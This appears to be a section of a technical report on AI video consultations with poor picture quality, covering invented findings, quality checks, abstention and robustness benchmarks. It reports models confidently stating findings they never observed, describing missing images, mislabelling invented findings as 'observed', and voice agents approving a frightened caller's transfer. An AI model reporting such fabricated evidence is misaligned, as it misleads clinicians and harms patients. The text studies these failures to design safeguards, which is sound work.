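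To help separate the causes, a tester could show the model the same tremor clip at 1, 5, 15 and 30 frames a second, with the same resolution and compression. They could also play the clip 20 times slower, which turns a 5 Hz tremor into one cycle every four seconds and gives the model four frames per cycle even at one frame a second. If the model recognises the tremor only in the slowed clip, the original clip gave it too few frames. Failure on both clips would be harder to interpret, because a slowed tremor looks unnatural and the model might miss it for that reason.

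### Contextual completion

When the video doesn't show a sign, a system should report that it could not assess that sign. AI co-clinician sometimes reported a finding anyway. In a qualitative analysis of 20 recordings, Shah and colleagues found that it confidently reported auscultation findings (the sounds a doctor hears through a stethoscope), although nobody had listened to the patient's chest with a stethoscope. In the pancreatitis case, it inferred rebound tenderness, a sharp pain when pressure on the abdomen is released, without asking the questions needed to establish it.

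Shah and colleagues attribute contextual completion to language models' training, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text. Case reports of pancreatitis often mention a tender abdomen, so a sentence about tenderness is a likely continuation. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. They report that the error happened "occasionally" but do not give a rate.

An invented finding can do harm even when it happens to be true. Suppose the construction worker's history alone gives a 60% chance of a rotator cuff tear, and a positive "empty can" test is three times as common in people with a tear as in people without one. A genuine positive result changes the odds from 1.5 to

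1.5 × 3 = 4.5

which is a probability of 82%. If the video froze during the test and the system reports weakness because the history suggests it, the probability should stay at 60%. A system that treats its own guess as a test result moves to 82% and has counted the history twice. A doctor who reads the summary would do the same, and might reasonably cancel an examination in person that the patient still needs.

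In a rough comparison from the AMIE (Video) study, clinical evaluators rated the avoidance of confabulation (making things up) favourably in 93% of AMIE (Video)'s consultations, 93% of the doctors' and 95% of the text-only AMIE's. These ratings are reassuring about invented content in general, but the rating item belongs to a group about management and safety and is not specific to examination findings. That may be why the text-only version did just as well. Evaluators can also easily overlook an invented finding that fits the case.

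Some invented findings are easy to block. Nagda and colleagues list examinations that ordinary video can't support, including auscultation, and expect the system to disclose this limit. Software could search every summary for findings from these examinations and reject any that didn't come from a suitable device or an earlier record. That check wouldn't work for rebound tenderness or a weak shoulder, because a patient can press on the abdomen or lift an arm at home. For those findings, someone has to establish whether the test took place and what it showed.

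### Describing pictures that never arrived

General-purpose models make a more extreme version of this error. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories, without supplying the pictures. One question asked what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". An answer counted as a mirage if the model described visual details without expressing doubt or mentioning that the picture was missing. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. Most did it 90% to 100% of the time when given extra instructions of a kind common in AI testing.

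Gemini 3 Pro tended to diagnose disease in medical images it had never received. Asadi and colleagues asked it 200 times to describe and diagnose each of five kinds of missing image, including a patient's own skin photograph. "Normal" was among the most frequent answers, but diseases together outnumbered it, and melanoma was one of the most common. If a patient's photograph of a harmless mole failed to upload, such a model might report cancer when it should have asked for the photograph again.

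Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard tests, including two of video understanding, with and without the images or video. Without them, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, but this figure includes lucky guesses. One test consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, so a model that scores 70% with the scans would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random. The paper's results also vary widely. On a test of expert medical questions, Gemini 3 Pro answered 78% correctly with images and 38% (758 of 2,000) without them, so it kept about half of its accuracy.

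The more convincing evidence comes from a small text-only model that Asadi and colleagues trained on questions about chest X-rays with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same collection, it outperformed the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. Because it never received an X-ray, it must have inferred many answers from the wording of the questions. A case history can reveal answers in the same way on a video call.

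When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. They infer that the model answered more cautiously and stopped behaving as if it had an image. Call software can detect when no new frame has arrived for five seconds and pass that information to the model, which takes almost no extra work. This might make the model less likely to invent a finding, though the experiment did not test this on calls.

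#### Does a worse picture make invention more likely?

The evidence above doesn't establish that a dim or broken picture makes contextual completion more frequent. Asadi and colleagues removed the pictures altogether, and Shah and colleagues observed the error without deliberately degrading the picture. *SOMA* found that models default to "right" when the picture doesn't make clear which hand someone is using, which suggests that they rely more on what is usual when the evidence is weak. But obvious damage to the picture could have the opposite effect, by prompting the model to answer that the picture is too poor to judge.

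To find out, a tester needs a case in which the history and the sign conflict. An actor could give the construction worker's history and then perform a normal "empty can" test, with the arm strong and steady. The tester would give the model the same recording at several quality levels and count how often it reports weakness. A rise in those reports as the picture gets worse would show that the model was using the history to fill in what it couldn't see, since the video shows no weakness. If the actor's arm were weak, the test would reveal much less, because a correct report could come from either the video or the history.

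### Labelling the evidence

Shah and colleagues propose that future evaluations require a system to separate what it observed, what the patient reported and what it inferred. They also suggest time-stamped transcripts, markers for each examination step, and tags that link every conclusion to the input it was based on. The construction worker's record might look like this:

| Statement | Label | Linked evidence |
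|---|---|---|
| Lifting the arm hurts. | Patient-reported | His words at 4:12 |
| The right arm sank during the "empty can" test. | Observed | Video from 6:03 to 6:08 |
| The supraspinatus is probably torn. | Inferred | Both entries above |

This is clearly better than a paragraph that makes all three statements sound equally certain. A doctor can check ten five-second clips in under a minute, while watching the whole consultation would take about nine minutes. The labels also make double counting easier to spot, because an inferred finding can't count as new evidence for the inference that produced it.

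If the model writes the labels itself, they are very little evidence that a finding was visible in the video. A model that invents a weak arm can also label it "observed" and add a plausible time. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions that models wrote with a picture and those they wrote without one, and concluded that a model's written reasoning can't certify that it used the image. The same is true of labels, because the model generates them as text too.

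A label does provide a specific claim that someone else can check. The simplest checks need no AI. The call software can log which frames reached the model and when, and the model should not be able to edit that log. If the model cites video from 6:03 to 6:08 and the log shows that the picture was frozen then, the finding fails. It also fails if the transcript contains no instruction to do the test and the patient didn't do it unprompted. If the model reports a 5 Hz tremor from a stretch with one frame a second, the finding fails because that frame rate is too low to establish it.

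These checks confirm that evidence was available, but not that the model used it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image, because when an image is present, the output alone can't show whether the model relied on it. A developer could likewise rerun a consultation without the video and see which "observed" findings remain. If the system reported weakness in 80% of runs with the video and 75% without it, the video would have made little difference to that finding. This doesn't prove that any particular report was invented, because a real observation and a good guess can agree. Adding recordings of patients with normal strength would make the comparison more informative, since a system that uses the video should report weakness far less often for them.

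A separate model could also review the cited clip without seeing the case history. Because it couldn't infer the finding from the history, its agreement would be stronger evidence than the first model's own label. It could still share the first model's weaknesses, as when Gemini 3 Pro repeated Gemini Live's errors on the same blurred pictures. Asadi and colleagues report that a related design, which compares answers with and without the image before accepting them, reduced a heart-imaging system's mirage rate to zero while preserving its diagnostic accuracy. The result is encouraging, but it comes from their own companion study and concerns medical images, so it doesn't show that the method would work on live video of a moving patient.

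The developer should keep both the full recording and the exact frames the model received. If the phone captured 30 frames a second and the model received only one of them, a doctor who watches the full video may see a tremor and confirm a finding that the model's frames could not support. Human reviewers need the model's frames to judge whether the finding had any support, and the full video to judge whether it was true.

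Developers who use Google's public Live API also face a technical obstacle, because Google says the API doesn't produce structured output, the fixed format that software needs to process labels reliably. A separate component would have to write the labels, much as AMIE (Video)'s Perception Agent keeps its list of observations separate from the Talker's speech.

Negative findings need stronger evidence than positive ones. One clear picture can support "there is a rash on the forearm", but "no tremor" requires enough frames over a long enough time, with the hands in view throughout. Five identical pictures of a hand, taken one second apart, could show a healthy patient or one with a 5 Hz tremor whose hand returns to the same position each second. The accurate entry is "tremor not assessed", and software could enforce this by requiring a minimum frame rate and duration for each sign. Signs that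 the system never mentions are harder to catch, because an omission has no label or time stamp for a reviewer to check. Someone has to watch at least a sample of consultations from beginning to end to find them.

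## Recognising an unusable picture, asking for a better one, and declining to judge

An entry such as "tremor not assessed" may be accurate, but it leaves the patient without an answer that a better view might have provided. To get that view, the system needs a quality check that tests whether the picture and sound are good enough for a given judgement, and a procedure to follow when they aren't.

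Suppose the construction worker begins the "empty can" test with his elbow outside the frame. The procedure might run as follows:

1. Measure the quality. The picture is bright and sharp, but the software finds a shoulder and no elbow or hand.
2. Decide whether the view is sufficient for this sign. It isn't, because the elbow and hand have to be visible.
3. Name the fault. He is too close to the camera.
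4. Instruct the patient. The system asks him to step back until his whole arm is on the screen.
5. Check again. The arm is now visible, but the window behind him has turned it into a silhouette, so the system asks him to close the curtain.
6. Judge, abstain or refer. If the view is now clear, the system runs the test and reports the result. If it is still poor after a set number of attempts, the system records that it could not assess his strength and decides whether he should see someone in person.

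Faults can be hard to identify because different ones can look alike. A blurred arm may come from a greasy lens, a long exposure or a weak connection, and the remedies are to wipe the lens, turn on a light or move closer to the router. The receiving software can't always identify the cause from the picture alone, but the phone could also send its exposure time and bitrate. These checks don't detect mirroring, which needs a separate check.

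### Good enough for which sign?

Whether a picture is usable depends on the sign being judged. Steady video of someone walking across a room lit by a yellow lamp is adequate for judging gait but useless for judging jaundice.

| Sign | What the system needs | What it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Gait | The whole body, including the feet, for several steps | A colour cast, some speckle |
| Jaundice | Skin or the white of the eye in light of a known colour | A low frame rate, a brief freeze |
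| A 5 Hz tremor | Both hands in view, at more than ten frames a second | A colour cast |
| Wheeze | Sound without noise suppression | A dark or frozen picture |

A single quality score hides these differences. A view that scores 95 out of 100 each for sharpness, framing and frame rate but 20 for colour averages 76, which sounds acceptable, but its colour is too poor for judging jaundice. The check should therefore compare each measurement needed for a sign with the minimum for that sign, and reject the view if any falls short.

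General tests of image models also suggest that the effect of a fault in a picture depends on the question. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that motion blur lowered an older model's score for reading text in pictures from 58.2 to 54.3, while its score on science questions with pictures stayed at about 65. The science score may have stayed steady partly because some questions were answerable without the picture.

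Nagda and colleagues make a similar distinction in their taxonomy for AMIE (Video), which assigns each sign or examination one of four feasibility levels, or in some cases a range.

| Feasibility | Meaning | Expected behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Ordinary video usually shows the sign, with little preparation. | Observe or elicit it. | Speech rhythm |
| Moderate | The sign may need good light, sound or camera position, or the patient's help. | State the uncertainty when the signal is limited. | Pain when the patient presses on the abdomen |
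| Low | Ordinary video is unreliable, and the sign generally needs a high-quality close-up, a trained helper, special equipment or a visit. | Be cautious and recognise the limit. | Rebound tenderness |
| Not feasible | Ordinary video can't show the sign adequately. | Do not claim to have assessed it, and recommend a visit or a suitable device when it matters clinically. | Sounds heard through a stethoscope |

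These levels describe what ordinary video can show in general, not what the current call shows. Gait abnormalities rate as high to moderate, but a phone propped on a table may show only the patient's chest. A developer therefore needs both the level, which a clinician can set in advance, and a live check of the picture. The level also indicates when the system should stop asking for a better picture. Better light may make a moderate sign easier to assess, but it won't help a camera detect heart sounds.

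### Noticing a fault without acting on it

The taxonomy has a separate row, "Environment and setup", for lighting, camera angle, sound quality and framing. The system should ask for better conditions before it interprets what it sees. Nagda and colleagues rate this as highly feasible, and it requires only a spoken request. Yet AMIE (Video) scored only 46% in this category in their automated tests, compared with 88% for pain behaviour and 70% for musculoskeletal signs.

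Like the tremor score, the 46% is an average mark, not a success rate, and it doesn't show which step of the procedure failed. But Nagda and colleagues describe one kind of failure that a better camera or microphone would not correct. In some tests, the system detected that the sound was poor but did not ask the patient to fix it. They don't say how often this happened.

They compare it with the results of *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026), which tested four commercial voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, using synthetic voices to make a caller's tone contradict the words. In one scenario, the system played an emergency dispatcher calling back someone who cried while insisting that nothing was wrong. All four systems ended the call routinely in all five runs, as they did when the caller was calm. In another scenario, a frightened caller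 authorised a bank transfer of $8,400, and the systems approved it in 19 of 20 runs.

Three of the four systems could detect the emotion when asked directly. One of them, Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, identified the distress, fear or sarcasm in all 20 runs of each emotional recording and in none of the runs with a neutral recording. A language model that received only the words almost never reported distress or fear, so the three systems must have detected those two emotions from the voice.

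Instructions helped more in some cases than in others. Bartelds and colleagues told four systems to pay attention to the caller's voice and not to act on the words alone when the voice signalled distress, coercion or insincerity. With this instruction, the systems escalated the frightened caller's transfer in five, four, four and two of five runs. With the crying caller, they mentioned the distress more often, but only one of 20 runs ended with the line still open.

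*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) acknowledges that it ran each condition only five times, which is very few, and that it lacks statistical analysis and any comparison with human decisions. Its experiments still support the diagnosis and suggest a remedy. Voice agents acted correctly more often when given a written description of how the caller sounded, and also when given an explicit rule for what to do about it.

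AMIE (Video)'s Perception Agent already keeps a written list of observations, which could include such a description. A developer could add a rule that makes fixing any fault affecting the current examination a goal for the Planner, so that "sound too poor to judge breathing" leads to a request to move closer to the microphone. Ordinary software should also enforce the rule by blocking any breathing finding from being recorded until the fault has gone. Bartelds and colleagues' dispatcher results are a good reason not to rely on the prompt alone.

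### Checking patients' photographs

Dermatology has the longest record of automatic quality checks for pictures that patients take themselves. *TrueImage* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2020) describes an early one designed to run on older phones. The program finds the skin in a photograph and samples 100 small patches of it. It measures fine detail to detect blur, checks very dark and very bright pixels to detect bad lighting, and compares the areas of skin, lesion and background to detect bad framing. It then assesses the photograph's overall quality and identifies any fault, so that an app can suggest a remedy, such as turning on the flash.

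At one setting, TrueImage rejected about half of the poor photographs and kept about 80% of the good ones. In the researchers' informal survey of 37 dermatologists, most said about one in five patient photographs was poor. At that rate, out of every 100 photographs, the program would reject 10 of the 20 poor ones and 16 of the 80 good ones, so most of its requests for a retake would be unnecessary. A more lenient setting kept over 95% of the good photographs but caught only about 10% of the poor ones.

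Vodrahalli, Ko and colleagues (2022, *Development and Clinical Evaluation of an AI Support Tool*) trained the successor, TrueImage 2.0, on photographs that patients had sent in. They collected 1,700, of which clinicians judged 37.6% inadequate. They then gave 98 patients at two dermatology clinics an iPhone 12 and asked them to photograph the skin problem they had come in for. If the program rejected a photograph, it gave the reason and let the patient try again, up to four attempts in all.

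About 65% of the first photographs were good. Patients took 1.7 photographs on average and spent an extra 30 seconds on the retakes. The number of patients with a poor photograph fell by 56% between the first photograph and the final one. The paper's abstract gives the fall as 68%, possibly because that figure leaves out the 13 patients whose photographs never passed the check.

The result is encouraging, but the study had no group of patients who tried again without feedback. Since two in three first attempts succeeded, a second attempt might have fixed many of the poor photographs anyway. The clinic was also better lit than most homes, and a coordinator made sure that patients understood the program. The program detected lighting faults least well, and these are likely to be more common on home calls than in the clinic. Given one photograph with a lighting fault and one without, it ranked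 them correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 84% for blur (guessing would give 50%).

The program also gave patients the reason for a rejection but no advice on fixing it. Better instructions would probably help. *Teledermatology Diagnostic Accuracy*, a randomised cohort study, found that diagnoses matched better when patients had help with their photographs, and better still when resident doctors took the pictures. But instruction has limits, even for professionals. *Challenges in Teledermoscopy Diagnostic Outcome Studies*, a review of studies that used dermatoscopes, describes one in which 36% of images were poor although the participating general practitioners had received an hour of training.

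The three dermatologists who labelled the photographs in the TrueImage 2.0 pilot agreed on whether a picture was good or poor in only 70% to 85% of cases, so even the standard for a good picture is uncertain. A developer can't expect a program to match that standard more closely than the experts match one another.

### Do multimodal models recognise a poor picture?

Tests in 2026 suggest that the medical model itself can't reliably detect whether a picture is good enough, although using it for this would be simpler than running a separate program.

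*Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer, 2026) tested 16 open models by having them rate medical images from 1 to 5. Pixelation, which replaces detail with coarse blocks, lowered the ratings by 20.6% on average, while changes in brightness lowered them by 0.8%. The small response to brightness may be reasonable, since a brighter or darker X-ray may still show everything a doctor needs. Irrelevant text also changed the ratings, which is harder to justify. Describing a clean image as the work of a world-class institution raised the ratings by 17%, and saying that it came from an old device lowered them by 15%.

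On a home call, a model might therefore give a clear picture a lower rating because the patient apologised for an old phone. Running the check without access to the conversation would prevent this. Developers also can't reuse one model's pass mark for another. The average rating for clean images ranged from 1.5 with one model to 4.0 with another, so a pass mark of 3 would reject most clean images with the first.

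Another approach is to rely on the model's confidence in its medical answer. This works only if the confidence is calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. In *MedQ-Deg*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested 40 models on medical images with three degrees of damage. They asked each question several times, measured confidence by how consistent the answers were, and subtracted accuracy from it to get what they call the calibration shift. Accuracy fell as the damage increased, but confidence stayed high.

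The size of that gap is hard to interpret, because consistency isn't a probability. If a model answers "yes" in eight of ten trials of a yes-or-no question, the formula gives a confidence of only 0.28. The gap widens as images get worse, which is more informative because the scale stays the same. Radiologists had also removed every image in which the damage destroyed the evidence. The right response to the remaining images was a correct answer or lower confidence, so the benchmark doesn't test whether models decline when they should.

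Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, tested that by giving each multiple-choice question an option to decline. They selected images that MedGemma, a medical model from Google, had answered correctly and confidently, then added noise or blur in steps until the picture was completely black. On skin lesions photographed through a dermatoscope, the model declined in only 35 of 9,688 tests with damaged images (0.4%). In all 346 tests with a black picture, it diagnosed actinic keratosis, a precancerous skin condition that was also the first option on the list.

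The model seemed far more cautious with photographs of the retina, and declined to answer for all 256 black pictures. But when Hao and Floresca moved the option to decline from the end of the list to the beginning or the middle, the model never declined a black picture. Its apparent caution depended on where that option appeared, so a developer who tested only the original order could have reported that the model declined every black picture.

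The model's uncertainty about its choice was a partial safeguard, because it was usually higher for wrong answers than for right ones. But once blur had made the skin diagnoses unreliable, 78.5% of the wrong answers still counted as confident. Hao and Floresca could also predict with high accuracy, from the model's internal activity, whether it would answer or decline. Such predictions may eventually be useful, but they don't show whether the picture justifies the model's decision.

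Another model in the study, Ovis, had the opposite fault and declined every undamaged retinal image. A model that always declines avoids wrong answers but is useless, so a fair test has to mix clear and unusable pictures and count both answers to unusable pictures and refusals of clear ones. *MMOOC* (2026) supplies questions for the unusable half of such a test, with blurred, obstructed or incomplete images for which "I can't answer" is the correct response.

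None of these tests used live video. Other models may also behave differently, because only MedGemma gave enough correct answers for Hao and Floresca's detailed analysis. Prompts can at least put the steps in the right order. *CLEAR* (2026) instructs a model to identify the faults in a picture, decide whether they prevent an answer to the question, and only then call a program that restores the image. On a medical call, the model should ask the patient for a new picture before trying restoration, which may add guesses instead of new evidence.

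### What a quality check gains and loses

In selective prediction, a model answers some cases and declines others. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its accuracy on those cases has to be read together with the coverage. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Smartphone-Based Patient-Initiated Store-and-Forward Teledermatology*, for example, excluded two submissions that were too poor to assess and did not ask anyone for new photographs. Two exclusions make little difference, but a system that discarded a quarter of its pictures could seem much more accurate than it would be in use.

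In a made-up example, a system receives 1,000 views, of which 200 are unusable. It is right on 90% of the usable views and 60% of the unusable ones. A quality check catches 80% of the unusable views and wrongly rejects 10% of the usable ones.

| | Usable | Unusable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All views | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Correct findings without the check | 720 | 120 | 840 |
| Views that pass the check | 720 | 40 | 760 |
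| Correct findings among those that pass | 648 | 24 | 672 |

Accuracy rises from 84% to 672 / 760, or 88.4%. Coverage falls to 76%, and 80 of the 240 rejections are needless.

The check reduces the number of wrong findings from 160 to 88. It also removes 168 correct findings, but 96 of those were guesses made from unusable views. The other 72 are a real loss, though asking the patient for a better view can recover many of them.

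Suppose the system asks for a new view after each of the 240 rejections, and half of the 160 unusable views become usable. If the check performs as well as before, it passes another 160 views, and about 139 of the resulting findings are correct. Coverage rises to 92%, and accuracy stays at 88%. Most of the benefit of a quality check therefore depends on what happens after a rejection.

#### When to decline

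How strict to be depends on the cost of each outcome. If a wrong finding costs W, declining costs A, and the system is right with probability p, declining is the better choice when

(1 − p) × W > A

If a wrong finding is ten times as harmful as declining, the system should judge only when its finding has a more than 90% chance of being correct. This rule requires calibrated confidence, because a model that reports 95% confidence but is right 70% of the time would give a finding when it should decline.

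Both harms vary with the sign and the patient. Declining to grade a mild rash may mean a few days' wait for an appointment. Declining to comment on laboured breathing could do far more harm if the patient takes it as reassurance, so the system has to tell the patient that it could not check and that the danger remains. The sound of someone gasping for breath is reason enough to recommend urgent care, without first asking them to find a brighter lamp. Nagda and colleagues expect the system to escalate in cases of severe breathlessness.

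### Who has to try again

A thirty-second request for a better picture is a small delay in a nine-minute consultation, but three requests for each of five signs would add seven and a half minutes. Some patients also can't do what the system asks. A frail person may be unable to move a lamp or hold a phone at arm's length, and asking someone with poor balance to walk across the room again for a better angle risks a fall. The system should ask whether anyone is there to help, try changes to the camera before it asks for another movement, and stop after one or two attempts if the patient is struggling.

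Repeating an examination can also change its result. The construction worker's shoulder may hurt more on the third "empty can" test than on the first, and in myasthenia gravis the muscles weaken with use. Checking the view before the movement starts avoids most repeats. When a repeat is necessary, the record should identify it as a repeat.

A check can wrongly reject some groups of patients more often than others even when its average error rate looks acceptable. In the made-up example, the check wrongly rejects 10% of usable views, which could mean 5% for the three-quarters of patients with lighter skin and 25% for the quarter with darker skin. If the check mistakes dark skin for a dark picture, better lighting might not help the second group, and the same patients would be rejected repeatedly. If all 80 needless rejections recurred after the request for a new view, coverage would reach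 only about 85%, not 92%.

There is little evidence on this. On photographs from telemedicine visits, TrueImage 2.0 ranked a poor photograph below a good one 79% of the time for people with lighter skin and 75% of the time for those with darker skin. Vodrahalli and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, but only 63 of the photographs showed darker skin, and the clinic pilot included no patients with the darkest skin type. Even a program that ranks photographs equally well within each group can give one group lower scores overall, so that a single pass mark rejects more of that group's good photographs. The gap in accepted pulse readings between the lightest and darkest skin shows how large such differences can be, though skin tone may not have been its only cause.

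Old phones and poor housing can have the same effect. A patient in a single room with one weak bulb can't move to better light, so repeated rejections waste time. Nurses in Thailand had this problem with an eye-screening system that rejected many photographs taken in ordinary clinics. To find such problems, a developer needs clinicians to label which views were usable, and must then compare how often the check rejected usable views across skin tones, phone models and types of home. Lowering the pass mark for the disadvantaged group would let more bad pictures through and give those patients more wrong findings. If the check is rejecting usable pictures, it is better to train it on more pictures from that group. If the pictures are unusable, these patients need another way to be examined, such as a prompt clinic appointment or a visit from a nurse.

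## Training and adapting models for degraded video

If a model could read dim pictures, fewer patients would have to move a lamp and try again. Many models read them poorly because they were trained mostly on clear pictures. A mismatch between training data and the data a model receives in use is called distribution shift.

This mismatch can cause errors even when the sign is still visible. Suppose a simple model has learned from well-lit photographs that healthy skin has a red value of about 150 and a rash about 190, so it classifies anything above 170 as a rash. In a dim room, all the values halve. The rash now reads 95 and the skin around it 75, so they still differ, but both are below 170 and the model classifies both as healthy. Training on darker pictures could fix this error, but it couldn't help if the rash and the healthy skin had the same value in the recording.

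Image damage can also make a model's internal representations of different classes more alike. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* cites a study of CLIP in which this similarity grew as the damage increased.

### Measuring the loss

The standard way to measure this comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, and added 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and compression, each at five strengths. The result is ImageNet-C. A model's corruption error for one kind of damage is

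sum of the model's error rates at the five strengths / sum of a baseline model's error rates

Their baseline was AlexNet, an early neural network. A corruption error below 100% means that the model makes fewer errors than the baseline. Relative accuracy loss instead compares a model with itself:

(accuracy on clean pictures − accuracy on damaged pictures) / accuracy on clean pictures

In a made-up example, the baseline's error rates under blur are 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, which add up to 300.

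| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean pictures | 90% | 70% |
| Error rates at the five strengths | 20, 25, 30, 35, 40% | 31, 33, 35, 37, 39% |
| Average accuracy on blurred pictures | 70% | 65% |
| Corruption error | 50% | 58% |
| Relative accuracy loss | 22% | 7% |

Model B loses much less accuracy, but model A is still right more often on average. At the worst blur, B is slightly ahead, 61% to 60%. The better choice therefore depends on how bad the pictures from patients' homes are.

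The ImageNet-C benchmark gives every kind of image damage equal weight, so frost on a window counts as much as sensor noise. Developers of AI for home video consultations should weight each fault by how often it occurs on real calls.

### Medical images under simulated damage

In *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025) applied the same method to medicine. Their benchmark, MediMeta-C, adds seven kinds of damage to five types of medical image, including blood cells under a microscope and photographs of the retina. They also built RobustMedCLIP by training a medical model on a small number of clean images of each type.

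On blood cell images, RobustMedCLIP had an average corruption error of 70%, meaning it made about 30% fewer errors than the baseline, CLIP. But CLIP was a weak baseline, right only 18% of the time on a task with eight possible answers. RobustMedCLIP's accuracy fell from 80% on clean images to 43% on damaged ones, a relative loss of 47%.

In the retina test, CLIP and BioMedCLIP each probably gave a single answer for nearly every photograph. CLIP scored 78% on clean photographs and 79% on damaged ones, while BioMedCLIP scored 21% on both. The only possible answers were normal and abnormal, and the two models' scores add up to almost 100%, which suggests that they chose opposite answers. A model that ignores the image will score about the same when the image is damaged, so a stable score doesn't show that the model is robust. RobustMedCLIP fell from 79% to 72%, which counts as worse than CLIP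 but may only mean that it was using the image.

*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes a related effect in general vision-language models, whose answers looked misleadingly robust to image damage. The damage affected the models' internal visual features more than their answers, because visual information did not carry over well into the answers.

*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five multimodal models on 500 questions about medical images. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, scored highest on clean images, at 67%, but lost 36 points on damaged ones. MedGemma lost the least, 3 points, although this is the model that diagnosed a skin condition from black pictures.

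The 36-point loss is hard to reconcile with other results. In *MedQ-Deg*, Liu and colleagues found that the same Gemini model lost 2.9 points, close to the average of 3.0 for all 40 models. Their test was gentler, because radiologists set the two strengths of damage so that a diagnosis was still possible. But if Cui and colleagues' damage had destroyed the evidence needed for a diagnosis, the other four models should have lost far more than they did. Cui and colleagues' figures also seem inconsistent. The losses they report imply an average of more than 10 points across the five models, yet they put the largest loss from any one kind of damage at about 8. Someone should repeat the test before a developer relies on the 36-point figure.

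Liu and colleagues also found that accuracy fell much faster between the first and second levels of damage than between clean images and the first level. A test with only mild damage could therefore miss the point where a model starts to fail.

### Do larger and newer models cope without special training?

*Response Wide Shut?* calls vision-language models "fairly robust" to many common kinds of image damage, and suggests this is because they have already learned from millions of poor pictures. The paper then concentrates on the kinds that affect them more, including noise, motion blur and poor focus, all of which are common on home calls.

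*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on video. It tested 23 open models with the same multiple-choice questions about clean and damaged videos of driving and daily life. Every model scored lower on the damaged videos, by 7.8 to 11.4 percentage points. The Qwen3.5 family shows the effect of model size, measured in billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training).

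| Parameters | Clean videos | Damaged videos | Points lost | Relative accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 66.4% | 56.0% | 10.4 | 16% |
| 2 billion | 75.1% | 63.8% | 11.3 | 15% |
| 4 billion | 80.9% | 70.7% | 10.2 | 13% |
| 9 billion | 84.0% | 74.6% | 9.4 | 11% |
| 27 billion | 88.2% | 80.3% | 7.9 | 9% |

He et al. conclude that increasing model size doesn't consistently reduce the loss. That is true of the points lost, although the relative loss falls with each increase in size. Making the model 34 times larger removed only about a quarter of the points lost, so increasing size alone is a slow way to reduce the loss.

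Newer models did not clearly do better. Three generations of Qwen with 27 billion parameters lost 7.9, 7.8 and 9.1 points, with the newest losing the most. He and colleagues had switched off step-by-step reasoning in all three, which may have limited the newest. In *MedQ-Deg*, GPT-5.1 lost 5.9 points and the older GPT-5 lost 3.5. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested three sizes of InternVL3.5 on difficult exam questions with pictures. Under the strongest zoom blur, they lost 11.1, 12.3 and 9.6 points, from smallest to largest.

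The strongest closed models may lose less accuracy on degraded video. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score, 87.8%, on He and colleagues' real footage of driving at night and in bad weather. That footage has no clean version, so nobody can calculate how much the conditions reduced the model's accuracy. A developer should measure the current model's loss before paying for special training, but shouldn't assume that the next model will eliminate it.

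The kind of damage mattered more than the choice of model. The table matches some of He and colleagues' simulated faults with rough equivalents on a home call. On clean videos, the models averaged about 81% on these questions.

| Simulated damage | Rough equivalent at home | Average loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Smeared glass in front of the camera | Greasy lens | 20.1 |
| Poor focus | A mole held too close to the lens | 14.1 |
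| Low bitrate | Weak uplink | 11.0 |
| Underexposure | Dim room | 9.6 |
| Motion blur from camera shake | Phone held in an unsteady hand | 7.1 |
| Errors in the video data | Lost packets | 4.4 |

Each fault was tested at only one strength, so the order could change at other strengths. Still, smeared glass did the most harm to all 23 models, and wiping a lens is free. The smear lowered scores by 27 points on simple questions about an obvious object or event, and by 14 on harder ones that combine several observations. Part of this gap may arise because the models already did worse on the hard questions, so their scores had less room to fall. But much of a physical examination consists of simple visual questions, such as whether the construction worker's arm is up or down.

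### Training on simulated damage

A developer can take a clean clip whose correct answer is known, damage a copy with software, and train the model to give the same answer for the copy. This training makes the model rely more on features that survive the damage. The method, a form of data augmentation, is inexpensive because one good recording can produce hundreds of bad ones.

Training on degraded video may help a model only with the kinds of degradation it was trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training a network on one type of blur did not prepare it for others, and training it on several types slightly lowered its performance. Developers therefore need to train on a wide mixture of faults and keep checking accuracy on clean images.

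In medicine, keeping the same answer for a damaged copy of an image can also be wrong. If heavy compression has erased the scaling on a rash, keeping the label "scaling" would train the model to report something the image doesn't show, which would encourage contextual completion. The correct label for that copy is "cannot assess". When Liu and colleagues built *MedQ-Deg*, radiologists reviewed every damaged image and removed about 8% of the question-image pairs, either because the image no longer showed the evidence or because the question could be answered from the text alone. Training data needs a similar review, at least on a sample.

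Colour shifts need care for much the same reason as flips. If the developer randomly changes the blue in pictures of skin by up to 20%, and jaundice reduces blue by 20%, the model learns to ignore the change it should detect. Applying the shift to a whole scene that includes a white wall is safer, because the model can then learn to compare the skin with the wall.

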